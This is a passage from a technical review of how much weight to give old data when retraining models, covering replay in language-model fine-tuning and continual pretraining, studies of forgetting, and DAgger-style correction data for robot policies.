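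The image result is weaker evidence. Jain and colleagues used a classifier trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images to assign CIFAR-10 labels to the CIFAR-100 photographs. The old data therefore carried information from those new images, which may account for some of the gain when the mixture contained fewer than 10,000 of them.

All of these models were small and trained from scratch, so the experiments test the statistical argument but not what happens when a finished network continues training. Jain and colleagues also found that training with several values of w and keeping the one with the lowest error on held-out new data works nearly as well as using the best possible weight. This simpler method takes more training runs but doesn't depend on the formula.

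### When the best weight is about zero

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gives a more pessimistic result for linear regression on a mixture of real data and data from a different distribution, such as text or labels generated by another model. With any fixed weight w on the second source, the error stays at or above about w²B however much real data is added, which the paper calls model collapse. In a test with 100 parameters and 10,000 real examples, the best weight on the second source was about zero.

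The Gaussian formula gives a similar result. With d = 100, n = 10,000, B = 1 and 200 old examples, w* is 0.007, and using it reduces the error by only 0.7%. If the weight shrinks like this as new data accumulates, the error keeps falling, but the old data contributes almost nothing. The practical difference between the two papers is how much new data there is per parameter. With plenty of new data, the only reason to keep old data in training is to prevent forgetting.

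### When old data changes the predicted label

In the Gaussian model, extra weight on old data shifts the estimate gradually, but it can change a classifier's answer abruptly, because a classifier picks the more likely label. Chen and Feng (2026) analyse this for problems with two labels in *Reweighting for Transfer Classification*. Their weight applies to the new data, so it equals 1 − w.

At any given input, each dataset has a "vote". Its size depends on how common the input is in that dataset and how strongly the dataset favours one label over the other, and its sign depends on which label that is. Suppose the new data's vote at some input is 0.2 and the old data's is −0.3. The mixed vote is

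0.2(1 − w) − 0.3w = 0.2 − 0.5w

which is positive below w = 0.4 and negative above it. A classifier that learns the mixture perfectly therefore gives the wrong answer for the new task whenever w exceeds 0.4.

In general, the label flips at w = 1/(1 + r), where r is the size of the old vote divided by the size of the new vote. For example, if an input is three times as common in the old data and the two datasets favour opposite labels equally strongly, the label flips at w = 0.25. This threshold varies between inputs, so a single weight can keep the right label for some inputs and reverse it for others.

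Old data can hurt performance on the new task even when it doesn't change the best prediction for any input. At w = 0.3 in the first example, the mixed vote is only 0.05, so a mistake there raises the mixed loss by a quarter as much as it raises the loss on the new task, and training does little to correct it. Chen and Feng compare two old datasets at w = 0.5, neither of which changes any best prediction. In both cases, the classifier's loss on the mixture is 0.05 above the minimum. Its loss on the new task could be at most 0.025 above the minimum if the old data reinforces the new labels, but up to 0.20 above it if the old data mildly opposes them.

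They also prove a limit on the value of old data that resembles the one in the Gaussian model. In their setting, old and new labels each follow a straight boundary, and the old boundary may be tilted relative to the new one. Up to constant factors, m old examples are worth

s²/(1/m + τ²)

new examples, where s is the strength of the old data's signal in the direction that matters for the new task and τ is the tilt. With s = 1 and τ = 0.1, 1,000 old examples are worth about 91 new ones, and unlimited old examples are worth 100. No learning method can beat this limit by more than a constant factor, because several different new boundaries are compatible with exactly the same old data.

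In simulations with 50 new and 1,000 old examples, Chen and Feng rotated the old boundary, a pair of spirals, away from the new one. Without rotation, pooling the data, which weights each dataset by its size (w ≈ 0.95 on the old data), was close to the best choice. At 90°, pooling was worse than using the new data alone. At 135°, pooling made the same mistakes across runs, while predictions with w = 0.5 varied from sample to sample.

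The safest method chose w by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the new data and tests on the rest. It kept all the old data in every training run, and used it in the final model only if it lowered the held-out loss by more than 0.01. It used the old data heavily at small angles and did not use it in any of the 100 runs at 135°. Its caution made it perform worse than pooling when the two distributions were identical and there was a lot of old data.

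Choosing w well doesn't make every old dataset useful. If the old labels are systematically the opposite of the new ones, reversing them would give an accurate classifier. Chen and Feng prove that, for the support vector machines they study, no choice of non-negative weights can match that accuracy, even if the engineer knows that the labels are reversed. Support vector machines are an older kind of classifier, and the exact limits may not carry over to neural networks.

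### Replay when fine-tuning language models

In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) tested whether old data helps a language model learn a new domain. They trained models with 150 million parameters on up to 4 billion tokens of C4, a collection of filtered web text, then fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens of new data. The new data was mathematics (FineMath), program code (StarCoder) or examples of following instructions (Flan).

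Kotha and Liang first tuned ordinary fine-tuning carefully, so that replay would not merely compensate for a poor baseline. The models could go through the new data up to 64 times before the held-out loss began to rise, a sign of overfitting. Kotha and Liang then mixed C4 text into fine-tuning at different replay shares p, which equal w if every token counts the same. They shortened pretraining by the number of steps that replay added, so all runs used the same amount of computation. The model had not seen the replayed text before.

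In all three domains, replaying some old data gave a lower loss on held-out new data than replaying none. Kotha and Liang express the gain as data efficiency, which is how many times as much new data ordinary fine-tuning would need to reach the same loss. The best replay share gave 1.87 for instructions, 1.49 for mathematics and 1.09 for code. Code also tolerated less replay than the other domains. It was the domain furthest from the old data, because C4's filters remove pages containing code.

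They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters on two tasks that were probably rare in their original training data. Meta has not released that data, so they replayed similar public datasets instead. On WebLINX, a test of navigating websites from demonstrations, accuracy was 32.86% without replay, and mixing in general instruction data raised it by up to 4.5%. They also trained on 200 million tokens of Basque text, and replaying general web text raised accuracy on a Basque reasoning test by up to 2%. A wide range of replay shares helped with Basque, so the share didn't need precise tuning. Replay added training steps in both tests, which is usually practical because fine-tuning is short compared with pretraining.

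### Showing the model the new data earlier

Ordinary fine-tuning starts a new learning rate schedule and resets the optimiser's running averages. Kotha and Liang also tried a single continuous schedule across both stages. It kept the learning rate high for most of training and lowered it sharply over the last 10%, when the model was training on the new data. They then added replay, and finally moved some of the new data into the first stage, mixed with C4.

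| New data | Replay in ordinary fine-tuning | Continuous schedule without replay | Continuous schedule with replay | Continuous schedule with replay and some new data earlier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | 1.87 | 2.77 | 2.06 | 4.80 |
| Mathematics | 1.49 | 6.37 | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| Code | 1.09 | 9.92 | 1.53 | 1.53 |

The first two columns of results give data efficiency relative to ordinary fine-tuning, and the last two give it relative to the continuous schedule without replay. In every domain, changing the schedule helped more than adding replay to ordinary fine-tuning. Kotha and Liang therefore ask developers to release a version of each model saved before the final drop in the learning rate, along with the optimiser's state, so that others can fine-tune from there.

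Moving some of the new data into the first stage of training (early exposure) helped a lot for instructions and mathematics but not for code. Replay alone gave 67% of the possible gain for mathematics and 46% for instructions, measured on a logarithmic scale. Replay and early exposure partly substitute for each other. When 75% of the code data appeared in the first stage, replay no longer helped and sometimes hurt. Both methods also reduced forgetting of C4.

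Early exposure probably helps because general text surrounds each repetition of the new data, which makes the model less likely to memorise it. But only someone who controls pretraining can do this, and repeating pretraining for each new domain is usually too expensive. Replay is more practical for everyone else.

### How far the statistical argument explains these results

In the Gaussian model, if training on the best mixture works as well as training on k times as much new data alone, the best weight on the old data is w* = 1 − 1/k. In the worked example, adding old data was nearly as good as doubling the new data, so w* was 0.50. The data efficiencies in ordinary fine-tuning would imply weights of 0.47 for instructions, 0.33 for mathematics and 0.08 for code.

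The order matches Kotha and Liang's finding that code tolerates less replay, but the weight for code doesn't fit. In the Gaussian model, any weight above about 0.17 would make code results worse than no replay. Yet the smallest replay share Kotha and Liang list is 0.25, and the best share for code still beat no replay. A likely reason is that fine-tuning starts from parameters learned on old data and stops early, so even a run without replay keeps some of the benefit of that data. Replay then adds a smaller gain than the Gaussian model predicts for the same weight.

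Other results fit the argument better. Overfitting after many repetitions is a sign of high variance. In the Basque experiment, replay reduced loss less with 200 million tokens of new text than with 40 million, as expected if replay makes up for scarce data. However, the gain in accuracy didn't disappear with more text. Replay also continued to help when Kotha and Liang made the models up to four times larger, so the effect isn't limited to their smallest model.

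The argument can't explain the effect of the schedule or the order of the data, because it describes only the best parameters for a given mixture, not how training reaches them. Kotha and Liang also observed a sharp rise in training loss during the first steps of fine-tuning. Replay reduced this rise slightly and may also have given the model more steps to recover. They could not tell how much of replay's benefit came from these effects.

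If old data helps only by limiting overfitting, a penalty should be able to replace it. Kotha and Liang tested this in a linear regression with 400 parameters, where the new solution was a small random change from the old one. Replay reduced overfitting when there was a moderate amount of new data, but a well-tuned penalty on the size of the parameter change worked much better. But in their language models, weight decay barely helped and did worse than replay.

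The penalty in the regression pulled the parameters towards the old solution, whereas weight decay pulls them towards zero rather than towards what the model learned in pretraining. The experiments therefore don't rule out that a penalty centred on the old parameters could match replay.

In the web navigation test, replaying general instruction data improved accuracy more than replaying demonstrations from Mind2Web, another web navigation dataset. As with the film and book reviews, the old data that looked most similar to the new task was not the most useful, so an engineer with several candidate datasets needs to compare them on held-out new data.

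## How much old data a language model needs to avoid forgetting

Estimates of how much old data a language model needs to keep its earlier abilities range from 1% to about 70% of the training mixture. They come from experiments that used different measures of success and amounts of new text that differ by a factor of up to a million. Kotha and Liang sought the replay share with the lowest loss on the new domain, whereas the aim here is to limit the rise in the old loss. In all of these experiments every token counts equally, so the replay share p equals the old-data weight w.

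### One per cent in short fine-tuning runs

In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025), Bethune, Grangier and colleagues tested small replay shares in 1,500 fine-tuning runs at Apple. They pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on web text, then fine-tuned each on 12 kinds of text, including emails, program code, legal documents and mathematics. They varied the amount of new text from 300,000 to 30 million tokens and set the replay share to 0, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% or 5%.

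Bethune and colleagues measured the loss on old data at the point where the loss on held-out new data was lowest, before overfitting set in. They kept the learning rate constant at a thirtieth of its pretraining peak.

Mixing in 1% of old text prevented most of the forgetting and barely changed the lowest loss on the new text. In one run the minimum came after about 1,800 steps, when the model had read only about 600,000 old tokens. Bethune and colleagues then fitted a formula to the results:

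L_old after = L_old before + A × D^β / ((1 + Bp) × N)^α + E

Here D is the number of new tokens, N is the number of parameters, and the other letters are constants fitted separately for each kind of text. Because p appears only in the factor that multiplies N, replay has the same effect in the formula as a larger model. For mathematics, B is 9,135, so 1% of old data reduces forgetting as much as making the model 92 times larger. For legal text, B is 263, so the same 1% is equivalent to making the model only 3.6 times larger.

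Replay multiplies the middle term, which I will call the forgetting term, by (1 + Bp)^(−α). For mathematics (α = 0.74), 1% of old data shrinks this term to about 4% of its original size, and for legal text (α = 0.78), to about 37%. With the fitted constants for all 12 kinds of text, between 4% and 49% of the term remains, with a median of about 28%.

The next table applies the formula to a model with 334 million parameters and 30 million new tokens.

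| New text | Forgetting term without old data | With 1% old data | With 5% old data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.013 | 0.004 |
| Legal documents | 0.066 | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| Wikipedia | 0.041 | 0.020 | 0.010 |

Replay removes a smaller fraction of the forgetting when the new data is Wikipedia, but Wikipedia caused little forgetting to begin with. It resembles the web text used in pretraining, while the mathematics text is very different.

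The constant E is 0.05 or 0.06 for every kind of text and does not depend on the replay share. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate. Pretraining ends with a very low rate, which improves the loss slightly, and fine-tuning at a higher constant rate undoes some of that improvement. For mathematics, a 1% replay share reduces the total rise in old loss from about 0.43 to 0.07, but E keeps it from reaching zero.

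The formula predicts the loss on old data with an average error of 0.49% of the whole loss, and forgetting is only a small part of that loss. If the old loss is about 3, the error is about 0.015, as large as some of the terms in the table. The formula is therefore more reliable for large effects, such as the benefit of replay for mathematics, than for the exact share of old data needed to remove the last few hundredths of extra loss.

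### Replay during hundreds of billions of new tokens

In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) started with a 405-million-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a varied collection of mostly English text. They continued training it on either 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer English collection with similar sources, or 200 billion tokens of German web text.

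They kept the total number of tokens fixed, so each replayed token displaced a new one. They also raised the learning rate back to its pretraining peak and lowered it again over the run. Models that stayed at the low final rate of pretraining forgot least but learned the German text least well. Raising the rate improved learning but increased forgetting, which made replay more important.

Before the new training, the loss on the Pile was 2.17. The table shows the losses afterwards.

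| Replay share | Pile loss after English | SlimPajama loss | Pile loss after German | German loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.44 | 2.50 | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.26 | 2.50 | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.21 | 2.51 | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| 25% | – | – | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.16 | 2.54 | 2.24 | 1.22 |
| New model trained on both datasets | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.26 | 1.25 |

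Including 1% old text in the training mix removed two thirds of the forgetting after training on English and about half of it after German. Ibrahim and colleagues chose 5% for English and 25% for German because these shares kept the average of the old and new losses close to that of a model retrained from scratch, while leaving room for more new text. That average was lowest at 50%, the highest share they tested, for both languages.

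The German results also roughly match the slope of the trade-off curve, w/(1 − w), which is 0.11 at w = 0.1, 0.33 at w = 0.25 and 1 at w = 0.5. Going from 10% to 25% replay lowered the Pile loss by 0.13 and raised the German loss by 0.03, a ratio of 0.23, which is between 0.11 and 0.33. Going from 25% to 50% lowered the Pile loss by 0.09 and raised the German loss by 0.06, a ratio of 0.67, which is between 0.33 and 1. Both ratios are approximate because the losses are rounded.

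Forgetting does not stop at any particular share of old data. Based on the averages, someone who counts the old and new losses equally should use about 50% old data.

A larger model gave similar results for English. With 10 billion parameters, the Pile loss rose by 0.23 without replay and by 0.04 with 5% replay, and the SlimPajama loss was 2.00 with or without replay. Ibrahim and colleagues did not repeat the full sweep at this size. They found that differences between replay shares appear very early in training, so an engineer can compare several shares in short runs before starting a long one.

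Adding one language after another is harder. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 99-million-parameter model trained on English web text, then French, then German. Its final loss on the English text was 4.70 without replay, 4.03 with 25% replay and 3.60 with 50%. Going from 25% to 50% lowered the loss nearly two thirds as much as going from none to 25%. A model more than five times larger reached 4.20 without replay, so in this case replay lowered the loss more than extra parameters did.

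Developers of large models have also replayed substantial shares of old data. Ibrahim and colleagues report that DeepSeek used 30% old data while continuing to train DeepSeek-V2 on 6 trillion tokens, and that Glorioso and colleagues used 60% while training on 50 billion tokens of high-quality text. Both models improved without severe forgetting, but neither example shows whether a smaller share would have worked.

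### How much new data a model can take

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *CMR Scaling Law*, looked for the largest share of new data that a model can be trained on without losing its general abilities, which they called the critical mixture ratio. Subtracting this ratio from 100% gives the smallest share of old data the model needs.

The researchers pretrained four models on 200 billion tokens of Chinese, English and code, then continued training on 20 billion tokens that mixed general and financial text. A mixture passed if the loss on general text ended at most 0.05 above its starting value and was falling again before the run ended. This loss typically rises at first and then recovers, and the recovery starts later when the mixture contains more new data. The second condition can therefore rule out mixtures that stay within the 0.05 limit.

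| Parameters | New data | Largest share of new data | Old data in that mixture | Pretraining tokens per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 460 million | Finance | 29.8% | 70.2% | 435 |
| 940 million | Finance | 34.9% | 65.1% | 213 |
| 1.6 billion | Finance | 41.4% | 58.6% | 125 |
| 3.1 billion | Finance | 47.8% | 52.2% | 65 |
| 460 million | Academic papers | 36.7% | 63.3% | 435 |

These figures are approximate, because Gu and colleagues trained on only a few mixtures, such as a quarter, a third and a half new data, and estimated the critical values from fitted curves. All four models passed with a quarter new data, but only the three larger ones passed with a third.

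The researchers attribute the higher ratio for academic papers to their similarity to the pretraining data, which was about 10% academic papers and contained less financial text.

They also conclude that larger models can take more new data, but all four of their models had trained on the same 200 billion tokens, so the smallest had seen nearly seven times as many tokens per parameter as the largest. Marek and colleagues found that longer pretraining makes a model of a given size forget more, so part of the difference may come from how little spare capacity the small models had left. The effect of size also isn't settled. *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models* (2025) fitted a scaling law to continued pretraining and found that the term for the change in data distribution stayed the same across model sizes when other settings were fixed.

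The critical share of new data also grows with the number of training tokens, and Gu and colleagues suggest that it would approach 100% with unlimited training. The two-parameter model described earlier behaves similarly, since a small w only slows its recovery. A share of old data that looks too low after 20 billion tokens could be enough after 200 billion, although the model would perform worse on old data in the meantime.

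### An estimate from the curvature of the old loss

Trying many replay shares on a large model takes a lot of compute. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating a good share before any further training. The paper tests this on OLMo 2 7B, which had trained on 4 trillion tokens of web text.

For a given mixture of old and new data, they compute the direction Δ in which the optimiser would move the parameters. They then find the smallest learning rate at which a step in that direction would raise the loss on some other task. By the expansion used earlier, with Δ in place of g_new, the old loss starts to rise above its current value when η exceeds

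η_c = 2 g_old·Δ / (Δᵀ H_old Δ)

Old data in the mixture makes Δ align better with g_old, which allows a larger step. Kalra and colleagues find η_c without computing the Hessian. They double or halve the step until they have a range containing η_c, then narrow it by bisection, which takes five or six evaluations of the loss.

They mixed the old web text with mathematics and measured the critical learning rate for several tasks. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the critical learning rate for the old loss was only about a tenth of that for the other tasks. When it was nearly all web text, mathematics and the test questions had the lowest critical learning rates. The curves crossed at about 70% old data, the mixture that permits the largest learning rate without harming any of the tasks.

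To check the estimate, Kalra and colleagues trained the model on 1 billion tokens with different combinations of learning rate and share of old data. Scores on GSM8K, the mathematics test, improved most with little old data and a high learning rate, but these settings lowered scores on MMLU, the general test. The best compromise was about 60% old data at a learning rate of 0.00003. For the more varied mixture that OLMo 2's developers used in the next stage of training, the estimate was also 60%, though the developers chose about 50%. Kalra and colleagues have not tested this second estimate by training.

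The agreement between 70% and 60% is encouraging, but it comes from one model and one kind of new data. The estimate also describes a single step from the starting parameters, whereas η_c changes during training. Bethune and colleagues' sweep measured a different quantity. The mixture that allows the largest harmless step can contain far more old data than a model needs to keep its loss within a modest tolerance at a low learning rate.

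### Variety in the replayed data

The replay share doesn't determine how many different old examples the model sees. Bethune and colleagues tested the effect of that number on their smallest model, using academic papers as new data and a replay share of 1%. They varied the pool of old text from 32,000 to 3.2 million tokens, and the model forgot less as the pool grew.

The more new data there was, the larger the pool of old data had to be. A small pool was enough for a short run on little new text, but with a lot of new text the model went through the same old tokens many times, overfitted them and did worse on other old text. If old data makes up 1% of a batch of 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens, each step uses about 330 old tokens, so a pool of 32,000 tokens repeats roughly every 100 steps.

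Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test of variety, using facts about invented people, in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 500 million parameters on biographies of 100,000 people, each with a birthday, birthplace, university, subject and employer, and then on 20,000 new people until it had learned the new facts. Without replay, its accuracy on the first token of answers about the original people was about 25%.

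An experiment compared two sets of replay data with the same number of biographies. One contained a single biography of each person in the old data, and the other contained two differently worded biographies of half of those people.

| Replay share | Accuracy on old facts, one biography for everyone | Accuracy on old facts, two biographies for half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 94.2% | 82.8% |
| 20% | 94.9% | 82.8% |
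| 33% | 95.1% | 82.6% |

Replaying old data that covered everyone raised accuracy on the old facts by about 12 points, while more than tripling the replay share raised it by less than one. Accuracy on the new facts was about 95% in every case. The gap was wider when only fully correct answers counted: at a 10% replay share, accuracy was 78% when the replayed data covered everyone and 60% when it didn't.

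Replaying some facts may also protect others. In the second column, if the model scored about 94% on people in the replay data, as it did on everyone under the first scheme, it must have scored about 70% on those left out, far above the 25% without replay. This is possibly because replay counteracts the shared shift that Palit and colleagues found.

These results don't show that 10% is enough for a real language model. Wang and colleagues could include every person from the old data in their replay data, but nobody can replay every fact in trillions of tokens of pretraining text. When the amount of replay is limited, it makes sense to vary the replayed text more before raising its share of the training data.

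### Why the answers run from 1% to 70%

Much of the disagreement disappears once we specify how much forgetting is acceptable. The runs of Ibrahim and colleagues illustrate this because they differed in little besides the replay share and the new language. The next table gives the smallest replay share tested that kept the rise in Pile loss within each limit.

| Permitted rise in old loss | New data in English | New data in German |
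| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | 0 | 1% |
| 0.30 | 0 | 10% |
| 0.10 | about 1% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 10% | more than 50% |

A rise in loss of 0.30 cuts the typical probability of the correct token by about a quarter, and a rise of 0.05 cuts it by about 5%. Under the limit of 0.05 that Gu and colleagues used, the same model needs 10% old data for one new dataset and more than 50% for the other. The German column is consistent with both the claim that 1% replay greatly reduces forgetting and the claim that a model needs more than half old data.

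The table also shows the effect of distance between the datasets. German text uses many tokens that rarely appear in the Pile, while SlimPajama draws on the same kinds of sources as the Pile. Distance increases forgetting without replay, but it doesn't always increase the share of old data needed. In Bethune and colleagues' formula, training on mathematics causes more forgetting than training on legal text, but a little replay reduces it much more, so at 1% replay less forgetting remains after training on mathematics.

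The amount of new data and the size of the model can also change, by a large factor, the share of old data needed. Bethune and colleagues' formula gives the share needed to keep the forgetting term for mathematics at or below 0.02, leaving aside the constant E.

| Parameters | 300,000 new tokens | 30 million new tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 41 million | 0.3% | 4.7% |
| 1.27 billion | 0 | 0.14% |

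In the formula, the share of old data needed is roughly inversely proportional to the model's size, and for mathematics a tenfold increase in new data raises that share about fourfold. These calculations stay within the range of the experiments. The formula predicts implausibly large losses for billions of new tokens, so it is unreliable at that scale.

Longer training does not always require more old data, though. In Bethune and colleagues' runs, more new text meant more steps before the loss on new data reached its minimum, and the model drifted further. In Gu and colleagues' runs, the loss on old data eventually began to fall, so a longer run could use a larger share of new data. The difference probably comes from when the runs stopped. A short run can end while the loss on old data is still rising, whereas a long run has time to approach the balance point.

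A replay share that works in one project may protect the old data less well in another that uses a higher learning rate. Many reports of a good replay share mention the learning rate only in the details. Bethune and colleagues found that a 1% replay share was enough when they fine-tuned at a thirtieth of the peak learning rate used in pretraining. Ibrahim and colleagues returned to the full peak. Kalra and colleagues varied both the replay share and the learning rate, and found that the best results for mathematics and for general knowledge came from different combinations of the two.

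*Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, concludes that 5–15% old data consistently preserves general abilities, with the best share depending on the task and model. But one of the six papers it cites for this is the one by Gu and colleagues, whose results correspond to 52–70% old data.

Short trial runs on a project's own data, using several shares of old data, are more informative than any of these figures, provided the engineer decides beforehand how much the loss on old data may rise. Another option is a method that adjusts the share during training. The table below converts each study's figure to a share of old data and lists the criterion behind it.

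| Study | Parameters | New training | Criterion | Old-data share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bethune and colleagues | 41 million to 1.27 billion | 300,000 to 30 million distinct new tokens, stopped at the lowest new loss | Most forgetting prevented at almost no cost to the new loss | 1% |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, English | 405 million; 5% also tested at 10 billion | 300 billion tokens in total | Average loss near that of full retraining, with as much new text as possible | 5% |
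| Ibrahim and colleagues, German | 405 million | 200 billion tokens in total | Same | 25% |
| Wang and colleagues | 500 million | Facts about 20,000 invented people, stopped once learned | 94% accuracy on old facts | 10%, the lowest share tested with stored data |
| Gu and colleagues, finance | 460 million to 3.1 billion | 20 billion tokens in total | Old loss at most 0.05 higher and falling again by the end | 52–70% |
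| Gu and colleagues, papers | 460 million | 20 billion tokens in total | Same | 63% |
| Kalra and colleagues, estimate | 7 billion | None | Largest learning rate that harms no task | About 70% |
| Kalra and colleagues, sweep | 7 billion | 1 billion tokens in total | Better mathematics with general knowledge preserved | About 60% |

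## Retraining robot policies on corrections and added data

A robot policy is a function that turns observations, such as camera images and joint positions, into movements. Engineers often train one by imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy a person or planning program performing the task. A project may have only a few hundred demonstrations, so its engineers can usually include all the old data in every training run. A more common problem than forgetting is that the new data, such as 50 corrections of the policy's mistakes, is too small to have much effect.

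### How DAgger works

A policy trained on demonstrations learns only from situations that the expert reached. After a small mistake it may face a situation that no demonstration covers, where it is likely to make another. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced dataset aggregation, or DAgger, to deal with this problem:

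1. The expert performs the task while a program records each situation and the expert's action in it.
2. A network learns to imitate the expert on this dataset.
3. The trained policy performs the task itself. For every situation it reaches, the expert supplies the action that the policy should have taken.
4. The program adds these examples to the dataset and trains the next policy on everything collected so far.
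5. After repeating steps 3 and 4 for several rounds, the engineer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

In many robot systems, a person watches the policy and takes over only when it is about to fail, so the new data consists of corrections instead of a label for every situation.

Ross and colleagues compare how errors build up with and without DAgger. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and the policy disagrees with the expert with probability ε at each step. If ε is measured only in situations the expert reaches, the policy's total penalty can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε. If ε is measured in situations the policy itself reaches, the limit is uTε, where u is the most that one mistake can add to the total penalty if the expert acts from then on. With 50 steps and a 1% error rate, the limits are 25 and 0.5u. When the expert can recover within a few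 steps, u is small.

One test of DAgger used a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. Adding more expert laps did not improve a policy trained on demonstrations alone, because the laps were nearly identical and didn't teach it how to recover. With DAgger, the policy almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so a policy trained only on demonstrations often got stuck against them. DAgger's policies also got stuck at first, but the expert's labels for those moments taught later policies to get free.

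### Why the guarantee depends on earlier data

Ross and colleagues prove their result using regret, which is the average loss of the successive policies, each on the data from its own round, minus the average loss of the single policy that fits all the rounds best. If regret shrinks to zero as rounds accumulate, at least one policy in the sequence does about as well in the situations it creates as the best single policy does on the pooled data. Training each policy on all the data so far makes regret shrink to zero if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it has at least some minimum curvature in every direction.

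Training only on the latest round doesn't have this property. Suppose a policy has one parameter θ, and its loss in each round is ½(θ − y)², where the target y alternates between 0 and 1. The target could alternate like this because each policy determines the next round's data. For example, a car that has just learned to avoid the left edge of a road may drift towards the right edge. The best fixed θ is 0.5, which gives an average loss of 0.125.

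A policy trained on all the rounds so far approaches 0.5, while its loss approaches 0.125 and its regret approaches zero. A policy trained to convergence on the latest round alone always ends up at the previous target, so its loss is 0.5 in every round and its regret stays at 0.375.

Ross and colleagues observed this kind of instability in Super Mario Bros. with SEARN, an earlier algorithm that trains each new policy on data from the latest round and blends it with the previous policies. It occurred when the newest policy completely replaced the others. Complete replacement worked about as well as DAgger for reading handwritten words one letter at a time, where the policy's previous guess was only a small part of its next input. Discarding old data is therefore riskier when the policy's behaviour strongly affects its later inputs.

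Keeping every example isn't necessary, because the proof works for any training method whose regret vanishes. In convex problems, that includes some methods that adjust the policy by smaller and smaller steps. The guarantee is limited for modern robots. Neural network losses aren't convex, and the result covers the best policy in the sequence, not necessarily the last. The number of rounds must also grow roughly in proportion to the length of the task, and robot projects often run only a few.

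### Frequent small updates

In *Compliant Residual DAgger*, Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested how often to update a policy. Their robot arm had to tip up books lying flat on a shelf so that they stood unsupported, and to fit a belt around two pulleys. The original policies, trained on 150 demonstrations per task, succeeded 40% of the time with the books and 20% with the belt. A person then corrected the robot by pushing on a handle while the policy kept running. The researchers left the original network unchanged and trained a small second network to add adjustments to its output.

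Two training schedules for the book task used the same number of corrections and passes over the data. Training once on 50 corrections, all collected with the original policy, gave a 100% success rate. The other schedule trained on 20 corrections, then updated the network after each of three further batches of 10. This became unstable, and the person had to make larger and larger corrections. The final policy failed every time because it inserted the robot's fingers too high.

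Xu and colleagues link small updates to catastrophic forgetting because each update trains the network on a different distribution. But their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of forgetting. After the first update, the person was correcting a different policy, so the later corrections may also have been worse data. The comparison also covers only one task. They mention two common remedies, retraining at the end on the corrections from every round and keeping the original demonstrations in the mixture.

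They also compared three ways of using 50 corrections. The figures are changes in success rate, in percentage points.

| Method | Books | Belt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrain from scratch on demonstrations and corrections | −1.67 | +5 |
| Fine-tune the original policy on corrections alone | −30 | −15 |
| Add a second network trained on corrections | +60 | +50 |

The first two rows are averages over three ways of collecting corrections, while the last uses only the best one. Part of the second network's advantage comes from force measurements, which the original policy did not receive. Fine-tuning on corrections alone (w = 0) made the robot's movements noisy and worse than before. Retraining on all the data kept the movements stable but barely changed the behaviour that needed correcting.

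### Giving corrections more than their share

Engineers therefore often give corrections more weight than they would get from pooling the data in proportion to size. If a project has 200 demonstrations and 50 corrections of equal length, pooling gives w = 0.8, with the demonstrations as the old data. A correction may also contradict demonstrations of similar situations. The formula for prompts with conflicting answers then applies to policies that choose actions by sampling. If a situation is a quarter as common in the demonstrations as in the corrections, a policy that fits the pooled data perfectly takes the corrected action only half of the time. At w = 0.5, it takes the corrected action 80% of the time.

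At w = 0.5, each correction counts four times as much as each demonstration, because a correction has a weight of 0.5/50, or 1%, in the objective and a demonstration has a weight of 0.5/200, or 0.25%.

In *Advancing Learnable Multi-Agent Pathfinding Solvers with Active Fine-Tuning*, Andreychuk, Yakovlev and colleagues (2025) retrained a network that steers many robots across a shared grid without collisions. Their program ran the network, found the point where its decisions had worsened the outcome most, and had a more accurate planner solve the problem from there. The first 32 steps of each solution became new training data. To prevent catastrophic forgetting, they made up each batch from 25% new examples and 75% original expert data.

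That gives w = 0.75. The original dataset had about 1 billion examples and each round added only 409,600, so with one round of new data, each new example counted about 800 times as much as an old one. The fine-tuned network had 2 million parameters and matched or beat an earlier version with 85 million. Andreychuk and colleagues did not report results for other proportions, so the experiment doesn't show whether 75% was the right share.

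Weights can also vary within a single correction. Xu and colleagues sampled the moments just after a human intervention four times as often as the rest of the recording, which worked better than uniform sampling. Also oversampling the moments just before the intervention lowered the success rate, because the policy was already going wrong and the person had not yet responded. They kept the stretches without corrections in the training data and set the target adjustment there to zero, so that the second network learned when not to adjust the original policy.

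In *RePO-VLA*, Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026) remove the part of each recording that leads up to the correction, because a policy trained on the whole recording could learn to repeat the mistake. In the first stage of training, they multiply the loss on the remaining part by λ and add it to the loss on the demonstrations. Here λ applies to the new data, so w = 1/(1 + λ) if recordings in the two datasets are about equally long.

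### Half the weight on the latest round

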